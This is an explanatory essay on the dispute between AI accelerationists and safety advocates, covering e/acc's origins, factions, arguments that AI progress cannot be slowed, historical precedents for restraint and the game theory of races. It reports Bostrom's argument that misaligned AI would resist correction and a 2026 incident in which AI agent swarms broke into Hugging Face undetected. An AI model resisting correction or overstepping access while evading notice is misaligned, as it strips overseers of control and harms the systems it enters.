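# Accelerationists, AI safety advocates and the dispute over whether AI development can be slowed

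## The two positions and how they formed

The dispute over artificial intelligence (AI) concerns how fast companies should build more capable systems, and whether anyone could slow them down. Accelerationists want progress to be as fast as possible, and many say that nothing can stop it. Safety advocates want companies to hold off on developing the most capable systems until there is evidence that those systems are safe. They range from engineers who ask for conditions on each release to campaigners who want a permanent ban. Both positions existed before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but they had few followers. By September 2026 the dispute had reached the White House, where President Trump rejected a call from several heads of AI companies for a slower pace.

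### Terms

The AI models in this dispute are programs whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable at a given time. GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in March 2023, was a frontier model then but is now far behind. A *training run* is the computation that produces a model or adds to its abilities. Computers process enormous amounts of text, code and other data, adjusting the weights little by little until the outputs improve. *Compute* is the amount of calculation this takes, which engineers count in floating-point operations (FLOP), single arithmetic steps on numbers with decimal fractions. The word can also mean the chips that do the calculating.

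A model is *open-weight* if its developer has published its weights. Anyone can then download, run and alter it, and the developer cannot take it back. *Distillation* means training a model on another model's outputs so that it acquires some of that model's abilities, usually for much less money. Open-weight models and distillation matter to any plan for a slowdown because they let a developer who is behind catch up with one who has stopped.

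### Accelerationism from Warwick to Washington

The word accelerationism came to AI from philosophy. In the mid-1990s Sadie Plant, a cultural theorist, and Nick Land, a philosopher, gathered students at the University of Warwick in England into the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit (CCRU). The group mixed philosophy with science fiction, occultism and dance music, drifted away from the university and fell apart in the early 2000s. Land treated capitalism as an autonomous force that remakes society and that can overcome its own limits if people intensify it. Human choice has little place in this picture. Mark Fisher, a member of the group, later described its work as a celebration of "the irrelevance of human agency". A critic, Benjamin Noys, gave the current its name. (Far-right militants use the same word for hastening social collapse through violence, which is a separate matter.)

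Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, took the name and some of the vocabulary of earlier accelerationism but dropped most of its gloom. Four pseudonymous Twitter users launched it in May 2022. The best known, "Beff Jezos", presented it as a product of the "tech Twitter schizosphere" and, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, admitted that the announcement was partly a joke. *Forbes* revealed in December 2023 that he was Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. In a March 2023 conversation, transcribed in diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), he recalled that the founders had bonded over mocking AI safety and effective altruism, the movement that the name e/acc makes fun of. Effective altruists use evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good, and they had come to focus much of their attention on the risk of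 human extinction.

In July 2022, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (Jezos and bayeslord, 2022) set out the doctrine and based it on thermodynamics. In practice, it holds that governments should leave AI alone and that many AI systems competing in a market will serve people better than a few under central control. The founders do not reject all safety work. The New Atlantis reports that bayeslord, one of them, called efforts to make AI behave as people intend valuable "reliability engineering" and said that the people he wanted to lose were the "apocalyptoids" and the power hungry.

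The movement's best-known text is *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published on 16 October 2023 by the investor Marc Andreessen, who co-founded the browser company Netscape and later the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The essay is about 5,200 words long, most of it in short declarations of belief. It opens by accusing unnamed people of lying about technology, praises markets and growth, and lists enemies. The British magazine Prospect picked out "trust and safety", "tech ethics" and "risk management" from the list, and The New York Times' *How AI risks are deepening divisions across Silicon Valley and Washington* adds "existential risk", the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its prospects. Andreessen is open about his debt to Land, crediting him with the term "techno-capital machine" and listing him among the "Patron Saints" of techno-optimism, as the technology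 writer Molly White points out in Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*.

The manifesto also makes a moral claim on which much of the accelerationist case depends. The claim is that AI will save lives, so a person who delays it is responsible for the deaths it would have prevented. This assumes that faster development would save more lives than it might take, which the manifesto asserts without giving an estimate.

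From January 2025, people who shared this outlook held power in Washington. Trump appointed David Sacks, a venture investor, to oversee AI and cryptocurrency policy in the White House. Sacks opposed state AI laws and dismissed the push for safety rules as the work of a "Doomer Industrial Complex", according to The New York Times. The Standard's *Doomers and boosters* credits him and Andreessen with considerable influence over the administration. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026), Katie McQue's guide to the factions for the American broadcaster NPR, calls this group the "tech right" and distinguishes it from e/acc by its nationalism. The tech right wants the United States to stay ahead of China, whereas Verdon writes about civilisation and its use of energy. The manifesto's influence is therefore hard to measure, since a government intent on beating China would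 probably have favoured fast AI development without it.

### The safety movement

Organised concern about advanced AI began with a small group. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist, co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000, at first to hasten superhuman AI. By 2005 the institute had turned to the dangers. In 2006 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson started the blog Overcoming Bias, from which the forum LessWrong grew. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, set out the concern in academic terms in a 2012 paper and his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

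His argument starts from the claim that intelligence and goals are separate, so a very capable system could have almost any goal. Staying switched on and gathering resources would help with almost any goal, so a system whose goals differ from what its makers intended would tend to resist correction. If it were also more capable than people, they might not get a second attempt. Critics dispute every step, and the last one depends on how suddenly such a system would appear.

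People who feared AI then helped found companies that now build it. The Standard notes that OpenAI's backers set it up in 2015 partly because they did not trust Google with the technology, and that they intended researchers rather than investors to have the final say over how OpenAI used its systems. Dario Amodei thought OpenAI took the dangers too lightly and left to co-found Anthropic in 2021. Both companies hired safety researchers and went on to compete at the frontier of AI development.

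In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, headed by the physicist Max Tegmark, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop developing systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the field, and Elon Musk signed. Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023) noted that the leaders of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft had not signed it. Yudkowsky thought the letter too mild and wrote in *TIME* that governments might have to destroy "a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Two months later the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement about the risk of extinction from AI, but it proposed no policy.

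The letter gave the movement a demand that outsiders could repeat. That spring, Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI, a Dutch protest group that wants an international treaty to halt the training of the most powerful models. In 2023 OpenAI created a "superalignment" team to work out how people could control systems smarter than themselves, but the team's head left amid a public quarrel in May 2024. By then, according to Axios' *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield* (2024), everyone claimed to support AI safety but meant different things by it.

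### Can anyone slow AI, should they, and will they?

Participants often conflate three questions. Whether anyone *can* slow AI depends on who controls the chips and the money, and on what rivals do when one developer stops. Whether they *should* depends on the benefits and risks of moving fast. Whether they *will* is a forecast about companies, voters and governments. Answering one question settles less about the others than participants tend to suppose. A slowdown could be possible but still a mistake, and someone who argues that competition will keep the pace high has not shown that a high pace is good.

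The table places the main groups. Members differ, and in the last column several groups have a hope more than a settled view.

| Group | Can anyone slow AI? | Should they? | Will they? |
|---|---|---|---|
| e/acc | Often no, because growth is a law of nature or of markets | No | No |
| Market optimists such as Andreessen and Jensen Huang of Nvidia | Yes, through regulation, which is why they oppose it | No | Only if regulators win |
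| Defensive accelerationism (d/acc) | Yes, in an emergency | Speed up protective technology first | Open |
| Laboratories that build while warning | Only if rivals slow down too | Increasingly yes | Depends on rivals and governments |
| Advocates of a pause or ban | Yes, by law and treaty | Yes | If the public insists |
| Critics who put present harms first | Yes, since people decide what companies build | Accountability for today's harms matters more | Seldom their main question |

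The first two rows show that the word "accelerationist" covers different positions. Anyone who equates delay with killing must believe that delay is possible, and Huang's call for light regulation makes sense only on the same assumption. The claim that nothing can stop AI is hard to reconcile with a campaign to keep lawmakers from stopping it, although a person can consistently believe that laws would slow AI in one country without changing the pace worldwide.

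Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed d/acc in November 2023 in reply to Andreessen. The "d" stands for defensive, decentralised and democratic. Buterin agreed that technology has done enormous good and that slowing it in general would be harmful, but he objected to treating all technologies alike. He argued that some mostly help people protect themselves, such as vaccines, clean indoor air and secure software, while others mostly help attackers, and that society can choose to build the protective kind sooner. In January 2025 he suggested that governments prepare a way to cut the world's available compute by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two if a dangerous moment came. That is a larger slowdown than many safety advocates ask for, even though d/acc takes its name from accelerationism. One weakness of d/acc is that some technologies are hard to classify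 as protective or harmful, since an AI that finds flaws in software can help both defenders and attackers.

Tegmark argued in 2025 that the safety side had also split into two camps. Camp A wants to "race to superintelligence safely". It believes that capitalism, weak regulation or China makes AI far beyond human ability inevitable, so its own company or country should get there first. Camp B thinks nobody should race. As evidence, he noted that people from both camps had signed the 2023 extinction statement, but when he invited the heads of the leading American laboratories to sign a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be safe, none did. In his account, Camp A also tends to favour voluntary commitments, while Camp B tends to favour binding standards like those for medicines.

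Tegmark's division explains why some people who fear advanced AI still build it. Camp A agrees with the accelerationists that AI development is inevitable, but shares the pause advocates' fear of the result. If development is not inevitable, Camp A loses much of its reason for building. But Tegmark leads one camp and named both, and people can refuse to sign a statement for other reasons. He mentions an employee of a leading company who agreed with the text but feared for his career. The two camps also don't cover every opinion. In an informal online poll of effective altruists with 39 votes, 26 per cent wanted a pause at once, 21 per cent wanted a pause if some threshold is crossed, and 13 per cent wanted no one ever to build AI of general human ability. Another 31 per cent preferred other regulation. A poll this small shows little about the movement and nothing about its wealthy donors.

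Both sides criticize the laboratories that build AI while warning of its dangers. Accelerationists accuse them of using fear to obtain rules that would crush smaller rivals, and safety advocates accuse them of racing. The New York Times' September 2026 map of the factions places Amodei among those who want to slow down, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Musk among those who have changed their positions, and the heads of Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta in the middle.

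Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team until 2020, and other critics in AI ethics reject the terms of the argument. They point to biased hiring software, surveillance, badly treated workers and the power of a few companies. White argues that effective altruists and e/acc share the premise that machines with general human-level ability are close, and that this premise draws attention away from people whom AI already harms. The two groups do share the premise, but it is less clear that it distracts, because a law that holds developers responsible for what their systems do could address both present harms and the concerns of safety advocates.

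Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, disagree with both sides about how quickly AI will change society. They compare it to electricity, which was transformative but slow to spread. They argue that new methods, useful products and adoption advance at different speeds, and that adoption takes decades. Unlike the accelerationists who follow Land, they reject the idea that AI determines its own future. They also oppose a ban, because they think drastic controls would make things worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. Their case is strongest on jobs and the economy, and weaker on harms that can occur before AI is widely adopted. For example, Texas Public Radio reported that in the summer of 2026, swarms of OpenAI's agents, AI programs that carry out tasks by themselves, worked together to break into the software platform Hugging Face without alerting anyone.

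The division into two sides is least accurate in party politics. In September 2026 Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and Bernie Sanders, a socialist senator, both called for restrictions on AI at the same conference in Washington. Sanders wanted an immediate pause, a permanent ban on superintelligence and a treaty with China. Bannon wanted a slower pace, a national regulator and no Chinese access to American AI. Both want to slow AI, but Sanders's treaty would need the cooperation with China that Bannon would cut off.

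### What the two sides disagree about

Safety advocates often suspect accelerationists of not caring about human survival, and accelerationists often suspect safety advocates of not caring about the sick and poor whom progress would help. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) tested whether disagreements about AI risk come from differences in values. They released the study in December 2025 and revised it in September 2026. It draws on 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast from April 2018 to March 2026. The podcast is a series of long interviews, many with scientists and technologists.

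The researchers had two language models separately extract what each guest concluded about AI risk and the premises behind it, including unspoken ones. A third model merged the results. The models sorted every premise into one of five types: a current fact, a forecast, a claim about causes, a definition or a value. The researchers then paired each optimistic argument about existential risk with each pessimistic one by a different speaker, which gave 9,182 pairs. In 82 per cent of them, the two conclusions could not both be true. For each of these conflicting pairs, the models looked for the "root" disagreements, those that do not depend on any other.

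People do not disagree evenly about everything they say, because each type's share of the roots differs from its share of the premises. The table gives both shares in per cent, for existential risk and for the parallel debate about jobs. Definitions make up the small remainder.

| Type of premise | Existential risk: premises | Existential risk: root disagreements | Jobs: premises | Jobs: root disagreements |
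|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causes | 28.6 | 40.1 | 29.0 | 37.8 |
| Forecasts | 10.7 | 25.7 | 18.9 | 47.8 |
| Current facts | 38.6 | 19.0 | 33.8 | 7.5 |
| Values | 16.6 | 11.1 | 15.8 | 6.7 |

Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, two of the guests, both regard extinction as unacceptable but disagree about the danger. LeCun, a pioneer of the field, thinks it is overstated. He expects abilities to grow gradually and good AI systems to check bad ones, as spam filters check spam. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, thinks permanent control is impossible. He expects AI systems to modify themselves, and he replies that nobody would be left to learn from a mistake that caused extinction. Across all the guests, pessimists most often described losing control of a system with the wrong goals, while optimists most often saw no credible near-term path to superintelligence.

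The result makes it less likely that the dispute is fundamentally moral, and an earlier project that brought opposing experts together for months reached a similar conclusion. But the result has limits. Two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of 200 extracted arguments, but that check does not show how well the models judged where two arguments diverge. The arguments also came from podcast guests, not from the senators, investors and protesters who fight over policy. The method records only what people say, so a guest who favours speed because he owns shares in an AI company, but defends it with a forecast, is classified by his forecast. And e/acc, whose founders profess "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", does differ from most people in its values, but Verdon was only one of hundreds of guests on the podcast.

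The researchers coded opinions about risk and did not ask whether anyone can slow AI. But the first root disagreement they found between LeCun and Yampolskiy was about pace, namely whether abilities will arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep up. Someone who expects safety measures to keep up has little reason to want a pause, even if they have exactly the same values as someone who wants one.

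## The argument that AI progress cannot be stopped

Some accelerationists, and some people who dread what AI will bring, argue that nobody can slow it. If they are right, there is little point in asking whether anyone should. They make four separate arguments, based on physics, the history of invention, profit, and the possibility that AI systems will begin to improve themselves. Each could support a weak conclusion, that someone will build very capable AI eventually, or a strong one, that it will arrive at about its present speed whatever anyone does. The weak conclusion would count heavily against a permanent ban, but it is no objection to *pacing*, which means limiting how fast the most capable AI advances without stopping it.

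### Thermodynamics

Jezos and bayeslord gave the physical argument in their 2022 notes on e/acc. It has two premises:

1. Matter tends to settle into arrangements that capture more usable energy from their surroundings and turn it into entropy, a measure of disorder.
2. Living things do this, intelligent ones do it better, and companies, markets and civilisations do it on a larger scale.

Some accelerationists conclude that futures with more intelligence are "statistically favored", and add that people should follow the "will of the universe" and help the process along. They cite Jeremy England, who worked at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, for the physics behind this claim.

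England (2012), in *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication*, asked how much heat something must give off when it copies itself. In principle, the collisions between atoms can all run backwards. A bacterium that has just divided could therefore undo the division, with one of the two cells falling apart into the food that built it. Nobody will ever see this happen. The second law of thermodynamics links how unlikely the reversal is to how much entropy the division produces. England published the result in 2013, and Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, writes it as

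Δs ≥ ln(g/δ)

Here Δs is the total entropy that each copying produces in the replicator and its surroundings, g is the rate at which each replicator copies itself, δ is the rate at which it reverts to its original ingredients, and ln is the natural logarithm. A replicator that multiplies quickly and rarely falls apart must therefore produce more entropy per copy.

England applied the idea to a self-copying molecule of RNA, a chemical relative of DNA. The molecule doubles in an hour and has a half-life of about four years, so copying it must release at least 7 kilocalories of heat per mole. The reaction releases about 10, so the copying is physically possible. DNA lasts far longer, roughly 30 million years by England's figure, which raises the minimum to 16 kilocalories. The same reaction releases too little heat for DNA to copy itself this way at this speed. England also estimated that the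 gut bacterium *E. coli* gives off less than three times the physical minimum.

The inequality sets the minimum entropy produced when something copies itself, but it does not require copying to start. A sterile puddle can stay sterile without violating any physical law. Rearranged as g ≤ δ × exp(Δs), the inequality limits how fast a replicator can multiply for a given amount of entropy. An argument that progress is unstoppable would need a minimum speed, which the inequality does not provide.

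Physicists take England's work seriously but disagree about how far it applies. Ruelle (2015), in *Biology and nonequilibrium*, derived the underlying relation by a different route and judged that it rests on sound physical ideas. Kolchinsky accepts the general framework but argues that the inequality cannot limit growth and decay rates. When he extended it to a population of n replicators, the minimum entropy per copy became ln(g/δ) + ln n, which rises without limit as the population grows, while a real replicator produces a finite amount of entropy. He concludes that nothing can both multiply and decay back into its own ingredients at fixed rates per head. Real organisms can instead decay into waste by a separate process, and then no general law connects the two rates. If Kolchinsky is right, the inequality does not limit the growth of bacteria in the way most readers have supposed, and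 it has even less to do with the growth of AI companies.

The e/acc notes also draw on a broader idea of England's, *dissipative adaptation*, which concerns systems that an outside force keeps supplying with energy. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, a post on LessWrong, works through the equation behind it and finds no error in the derivation. The equation calculates which of two states a system is more likely to end up in. The answer depends on how close each state is to thermal equilibrium, how easily the system could revert, how much energy it dissipates on the way, and how evenly it does so across the possible paths. More dissipation makes a state more likely only if the other three factors are equal, which they rarely are. Bare soil turns sunlight into heat about as well as a tree does, and Mercury, which is lifeless, receives and dissipates roughly as much solar energy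 as the Earth.

The universe as a whole is a worse fit, because physicists know of no outside force that feeds it energy. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* also calculates that dropping a colony's food into a black hole would produce more entropy than any number of generations of bacteria could, and therefore rejects entropy as a guide to which futures are likely or good. A national economy does have an outside source of energy, so the theory might apply to it in principle. But nobody has calculated the four quantities for an economy, and the same physics would hold whether the world reached a given level of AI in five years or thirty.

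Even a real tendency towards more intelligence would not mean that people ought to help it. The post's author points out that high infant mortality was also natural, and people were right to fight it. The author adds that a tendency people can choose to resist cannot be very strong, since someone who falls out of an aeroplane cannot choose to resist gravity. Jezos and bayeslord concede that people have a choice when they set out to "help its acceleration rather than attempt to decelerate it". A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum, in *What are some good critiques of e/acc*, reports that supporters answer the objection about values by saying it is pointless to fight the universe. That reply replaces the claim that acceleration is good with the claim that it is inevitable, and England's physics supports neither.

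### Simultaneous discovery

A better argument draws on the history of invention. Newton and Leibniz both developed calculus, Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection, and Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone on the same day in 1876. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. The argument is that several people tend to reach the same result once the necessary knowledge exists, and that because the knowledge behind advanced AI exists in many places, another group will succeed if one abstains.

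This argument is a form of *technological determinism*, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society adapts to it. The economist Robert Heilbroner defended a cautious version in 1967. He cited simultaneous invention as evidence that technologies arrive in a fairly fixed order, because each one depends on earlier tools and knowledge. But he thought technology drives society most strongly in economies where market forces have freed it to develop and institutions for guiding it are still rudimentary.

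The evidence supports the weak conclusion much better than the strong one. In 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton reported on 264 multiple discoveries. The independent discoverers arrived within a year of each other in only about a fifth of these cases, and ten or more years apart in about a third. Lists of multiple discoveries are also biased, because they cannot include discoveries that one person made and no one else would have repeated for a century, or those that no one has made yet.

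Even if a technology is inevitable, when it arrives can depend on what governments decide, as it did with the atomic bomb. After German chemists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, physicists in several countries saw that a bomb might be possible, and it is very likely that one of those countries would eventually have built one. But the United States tested its bomb in July 1945 because its government had spent about two billion dollars on the project during a war. The Soviet Union followed in 1949, with help from spies, and Britain in 1952. Without the American programme, the first test could easily have come years later.

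AI developers share far more knowledge than wartime physicists did, through published papers and open-weight models, so a second group could probably follow a first more quickly. But a frontier training run needs a great many specialised chips, which an isolated inventor cannot obtain. Simultaneous discovery is common when the main requirement is an idea, so it is weaker evidence about projects that depend mainly on industrial facilities.

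### Profit

The economic argument is that the prospect of profit, rather than an inventor's curiosity, drives AI development. AI that can do much of the work people do for pay would be worth an enormous amount. Many companies and governments want that money, and if one declines to pursue it, another will. Competition strengthens this incentive. Rodriguez (2026) explains in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that a company that slows down alone may lose customers, investors and researchers to its rivals.

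The premises are plausible, but they show only that people will want to build AI. Builders also need chips, electricity, staff and permission to sell their products, and governments can affect each of these. The law affects profits too. A company would expect to earn less from rushing if it had to pay for the damage its systems caused, or if it could not sell a model before passing a safety test. Investors would still want to build AI under such rules, but they might invest less at a time and wait longer for a return.

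Jezos and bayeslord answer that an economy is a chaotic system that planners see only in part, so attempts to control it from the top fail. Economists have long made a similar argument against central planning, and it is a good reason to doubt a government that claims to know which AI products people will need in 2035. The argument has less force against a limit on the size of training runs. Such a limit might be a bad idea, but the complexity of the economy does not make it impossible, just as a city can enforce a speed limit without predicting the route of every car.

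### If an intelligence explosion is possible

The newest version of the argument comes from the economics writer Noah Smith, who does not favor the outcome. In November 2026 he published *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, also titled *Godlike AI Is Coming, Whether We Pace The Frontier Or Not*, on Noahpinion. An *intelligence explosion* is a process in which AI gets better at improving AI, each improvement speeds up the next, and AI's abilities quickly come to far exceed human ones. Smith leaves open the empirical question of whether research done by AI can speed itself up in this way, and asks what would follow if it could.

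Smith argues that if an intelligence explosion is possible, it will happen. In his account, the explosion starts once AI reaches a certain level of ability. If AI keeps improving at all, it will reach that level, and slower progress only changes the date. Only a complete halt would prevent the explosion, and Smith thinks a complete halt is impossible. He relies on the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who argued in 1993 that the economic, military and even artistic advantages of automation are too great for laws against it to hold. Vinge wrote that prohibiting such advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first".

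The arithmetic is correct. If the threshold lies a distance D beyond today's systems and ability grows at a steady rate r, AI reaches the threshold in D/r years. Halving r doubles the wait, dividing r by ten multiplies it by ten, and only r = 0 makes it endless. In Smith's examples, progress at half speed would move the explosion from 2032 to 2037, or from 2028 to 2030.

Those examples show that the pace can change. Smith says that people could slow AI development if they "got sufficiently scared", so he rejects the strong conclusion and defends the weak one. But he denies that the extra years are worth much. He jokes that they would let people spend time with their families and try new restaurants while they waited for "the computer gods".

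Advocates of pacing want time for *alignment* research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. Smith replies that in an intelligence explosion this research would fall behind at once, and that a superintelligent AI would decide on its own alignment. But his reply only addresses what happens after the threshold. People will have built the system that crosses it, and what they learn beforehand could affect the goals it starts with. Smith also allows that pacing might help in a world of "steady linear AI progress", and he describes AI as improving at a steady rate now. So even on his view, alignment research might help during five more years before the threshold. If the research makes no progress on today's systems, he is right that the time is wasted.

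People may also be able to influence when AI reaches the threshold. An AI system that does research needs chips and electricity, and for now people decide how much it gets and how closely to supervise it. They could limit AI-run research while letting other uses of AI continue. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote in late 2026 that "we may want limits on this process", in a reply to critics that appears in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter post *Being Against Handoverism*. He added that the company did not expect it to be safe for its Claude models to build successive frontier models without meaningful human supervision. A limit that one company sets does not bind the others, so Vinge's argument still applies.

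Smith also argues that AI will look godlike even without an intelligence explosion, because at the current steady rate he expects it to surpass people in most fields within fairly few years. That is a good reason to prepare for very capable AI. But the forecast assumes that the current rate continues, so it cannot show that nobody could change that rate.

### When people have held back

Vinge's claim about what happens when governments forbid something useful can be checked against past cases. Katja Grace, a researcher at the forecasting group AI Impacts, gathered many of them in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). She argued that societies often restrain technologies, sometimes foolishly, and that people worried about AI had dismissed slowing it down too quickly. One of her examples is a vaccine against group A streptococcus, the bacterium that causes strep throat and some deadly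 infections. American regulators kept the vaccine out of human trials from the 1970s to the 2000s, although by her figure the bacterium was killing 500,000 people a year. Four other cases come up often in arguments about AI.

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines DNA from different organisms. They feared that bacteria carrying new genes for drug resistance, or DNA from cancer viruses, might escape and spread. By Berg's account, everyone complied. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume with safeguards that matched the danger, but that some experiments should remain off limits. The US National Institutes of Health issued rules in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years as the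 feared accidents failed to occur. Genentech, founded in 1976, had bacteria making human insulin by 1978. Because the moratorium lasted only about seven months, it is a precedent for a short pause with a clear purpose but a poor one for a lasting ban.

**Human germline editing** changes an embryo's DNA in ways that pass to later generations. In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit in Washington declared that it would be irresponsible to start pregnancies with edited embryos until researchers had settled the safety questions and society had broadly agreed. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. A third child followed, and in December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison. As of 2025 nobody else had publicly claimed such a birth, although American start-ups had begun raising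 money for research on edited embryos. He Jiankui broke the norm with equipment that many laboratories own, but his arrest and the outcry helped to prevent embryo editing from becoming a business.

President Nixon ended the American offensive biological weapons programme in November 1969. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing or stockpiling these weapons, opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history, with tens of thousands of staff. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and President Yeltsin admitted the cause only in 1992. The treaty has no inspections. It helped to make biological weapons disreputable, and most countries have never built them, but it did not stop the Soviet Union, the signatory that most wanted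 them.

American utilities ordered dozens of nuclear reactors in 1973 and, after 1978, none for about three decades. Orders had already slumped before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. Rising costs, slower growth in demand, public opposition and stricter regulation all contributed, and historians disagree about how much each mattered. Germany closed its last reactors in April 2023, while France relied on nuclear power for most of its electricity and China kept building reactors. Nuclear power's share of the world's electricity has fallen by about half since the mid-1990s. This decline required no treaty, even though promoters had seen nuclear power as the obvious future of energy.

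These cases are hard to reconcile with the strong conclusion that AI progress cannot be stopped. People have delayed technologies for months or decades, and others did not always rush to develop them instead. The usual reply is that none of these technologies promised anything like the profit or military power that advanced AI does. This reply has force, because Nixon gave up biological weapons that his advisers thought added little to a nuclear arsenal, and no fertility clinic could earn what a company would earn from software that does most office work. The Soviet government did expect a military advantage from biological weapons, and it secretly violated the ban on them.

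Nuclear weapons are a partial counterexample, because few countries have them despite their undoubted military value. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. Sixty years later nine did, and South Africa had built six bombs and dismantled them. Treaties, alliances and controls on nuclear materials all helped limit the spread. But the countries that already had the bomb kept it, and the United States and the Soviet Union went on to build tens of thousands more. This suggests that governments can more easily keep a decisive technology from spreading than persuade its leading developers to hold back.

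Grace instead replies that a machine likely to destroy everyone, including its builders, is not worth having, so the incentive to build it depends on how dangerous people believe it is. If governments came to believe the technology was that dangerous, they would have much less reason to race. Many do not believe this now, and a government that thinks the danger is small will see mainly the profit and power. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes a middle position. It says political will could change dramatically as AI transforms the world, and finds "many precedents for effort on the relevant scale" when the will is there. But it is fairly pessimistic about regulation even within one country, and more so about international agreements.

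### Whether the belief makes itself true

A prediction about what AI companies will do can change what they do. In a simple model, a company thinks there is a chance p that its rivals will follow if it slows down. It would gain B from a joint slowdown and lose C by slowing down alone, so slowing down benefits it on average when pB is greater than (1 − p)C. If B and C are equal, it should slow down whenever p is above one half. If executives everywhere are convinced that p is close to zero, they will all carry on, and each will see the others racing as expected. The model applies only to companies that would prefer a joint slowdown. A company that puts winning above everything else will race whatever it believes about the others.

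Something like this happened with the atomic bomb. Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project, the American programme, because they feared that Germany would build a bomb first, but the German army had largely given up on one in 1942. When it became clear late in 1944 that there was no German bomb, the physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project on grounds of conscience. Almost all of his colleagues stayed, so by then the work no longer depended on the original fear of a German bomb.

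There are signs of the same belief in the AI industry. *What if we just didn't build AGI?*, an Effective Altruism Forum post written after a twelve-week course on AI safety, says that some circles treat the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with broadly human abilities, as axiomatic and discuss when it will come and how disruptive it will be. Ruxandra Teslo, whom *Being Against Handoverism* quotes, told The New York Times that she found a "feeling of inevitability and helplessness" among the people who build AI. She said some of them want an outside force to stop them because they feel they cannot stop on their own. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" replied that organisations of every kind end up hastening AI, whatever their original goal, because those that bet on it succeed. These impressions from a few insiders are consistent with a belief that sustains itself,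 but also with a race that would go on whatever anyone believed.

In November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, publicly attacked the belief that AI progress cannot be stopped. He posted a long statement on 22 November, days after a mathematician at Anthropic claimed to have proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem, with Claude's help. "Superintelligence is arriving", Wang wrote, and he thought it hard to imagine people staying in control of AI that improves itself without constraint. According to TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*, he also criticised the industry's "lazy" habit of assuming that superintelligence is inevitable and then asking only how to develop it safely. The next day he added that "this path is not inevitable" and that leaders matter more than ever, according to ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence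 Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026).

Wang still expects superintelligence to arrive, but he rejects the idea that it must come by the industry's "default path" and end with a "handover" of society to AI. As evidence that companies have a choice, he said that Meta had delayed its Muse model for months and that Mark Zuckerberg had called on all laboratories to spend most of their compute on serving customers rather than on self-improving AI. The delay is a small example of a company choosing a slower pace. Zuckerberg's proposal would also suit Meta, which has billions of users to serve.

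Will Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, agreed with the post's main point. But in a reply that appears in Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, he pointed out that Wang had not said that Meta would slow down or stop, or that governments should intervene. Fithian proposed immediately stopping the training of new frontier models and negotiating an international agreement with China. He thought industry leaders would avoid that option because it would take power out of their hands. Rivals deciding whether a slowdown is likely will look at what Meta does with its chips, and Wang's post did not commit the company to any change.

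## Races between companies and between the United States and China

A company can want AI development to slow down and still race, because what it gains depends on what its rivals do. Game theorists distinguish two such situations. In a *prisoner's dilemma*, a company does best by racing even if it is certain that its rival will slow down. In a *stag hunt*, it would prefer to slow down along with its rival and races only because it doubts that the rival will. Companies in a stag hunt need assurance that their rivals will slow down, but in a prisoner's dilemma that assurance is not enough, and something has to make racing less attractive.

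### When racing is the best reply

Suppose companies A and B each decide whether to slow down or race. Each cell below gives A's payoff and then B's. The numbers are invented for illustration.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If company B slows down, company A earns 4 points by racing and 3 by slowing down. If B races, A earns 1 by racing and 0 by slowing down. Racing is better for A in either case, and the same is true for B, so both race and earn 1, although both would prefer the 3 they would earn by slowing down together. Promises to slow down don't help, since each company gains by breaking its own. A fine of more than 1 point for racing would help, because slowing down would then be better whatever the other company did. Companies that face the same choice repeatedly can also restrain each other by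 threatening to race next time, but the threat doesn't work if they expect the winner of this race to end the contest.

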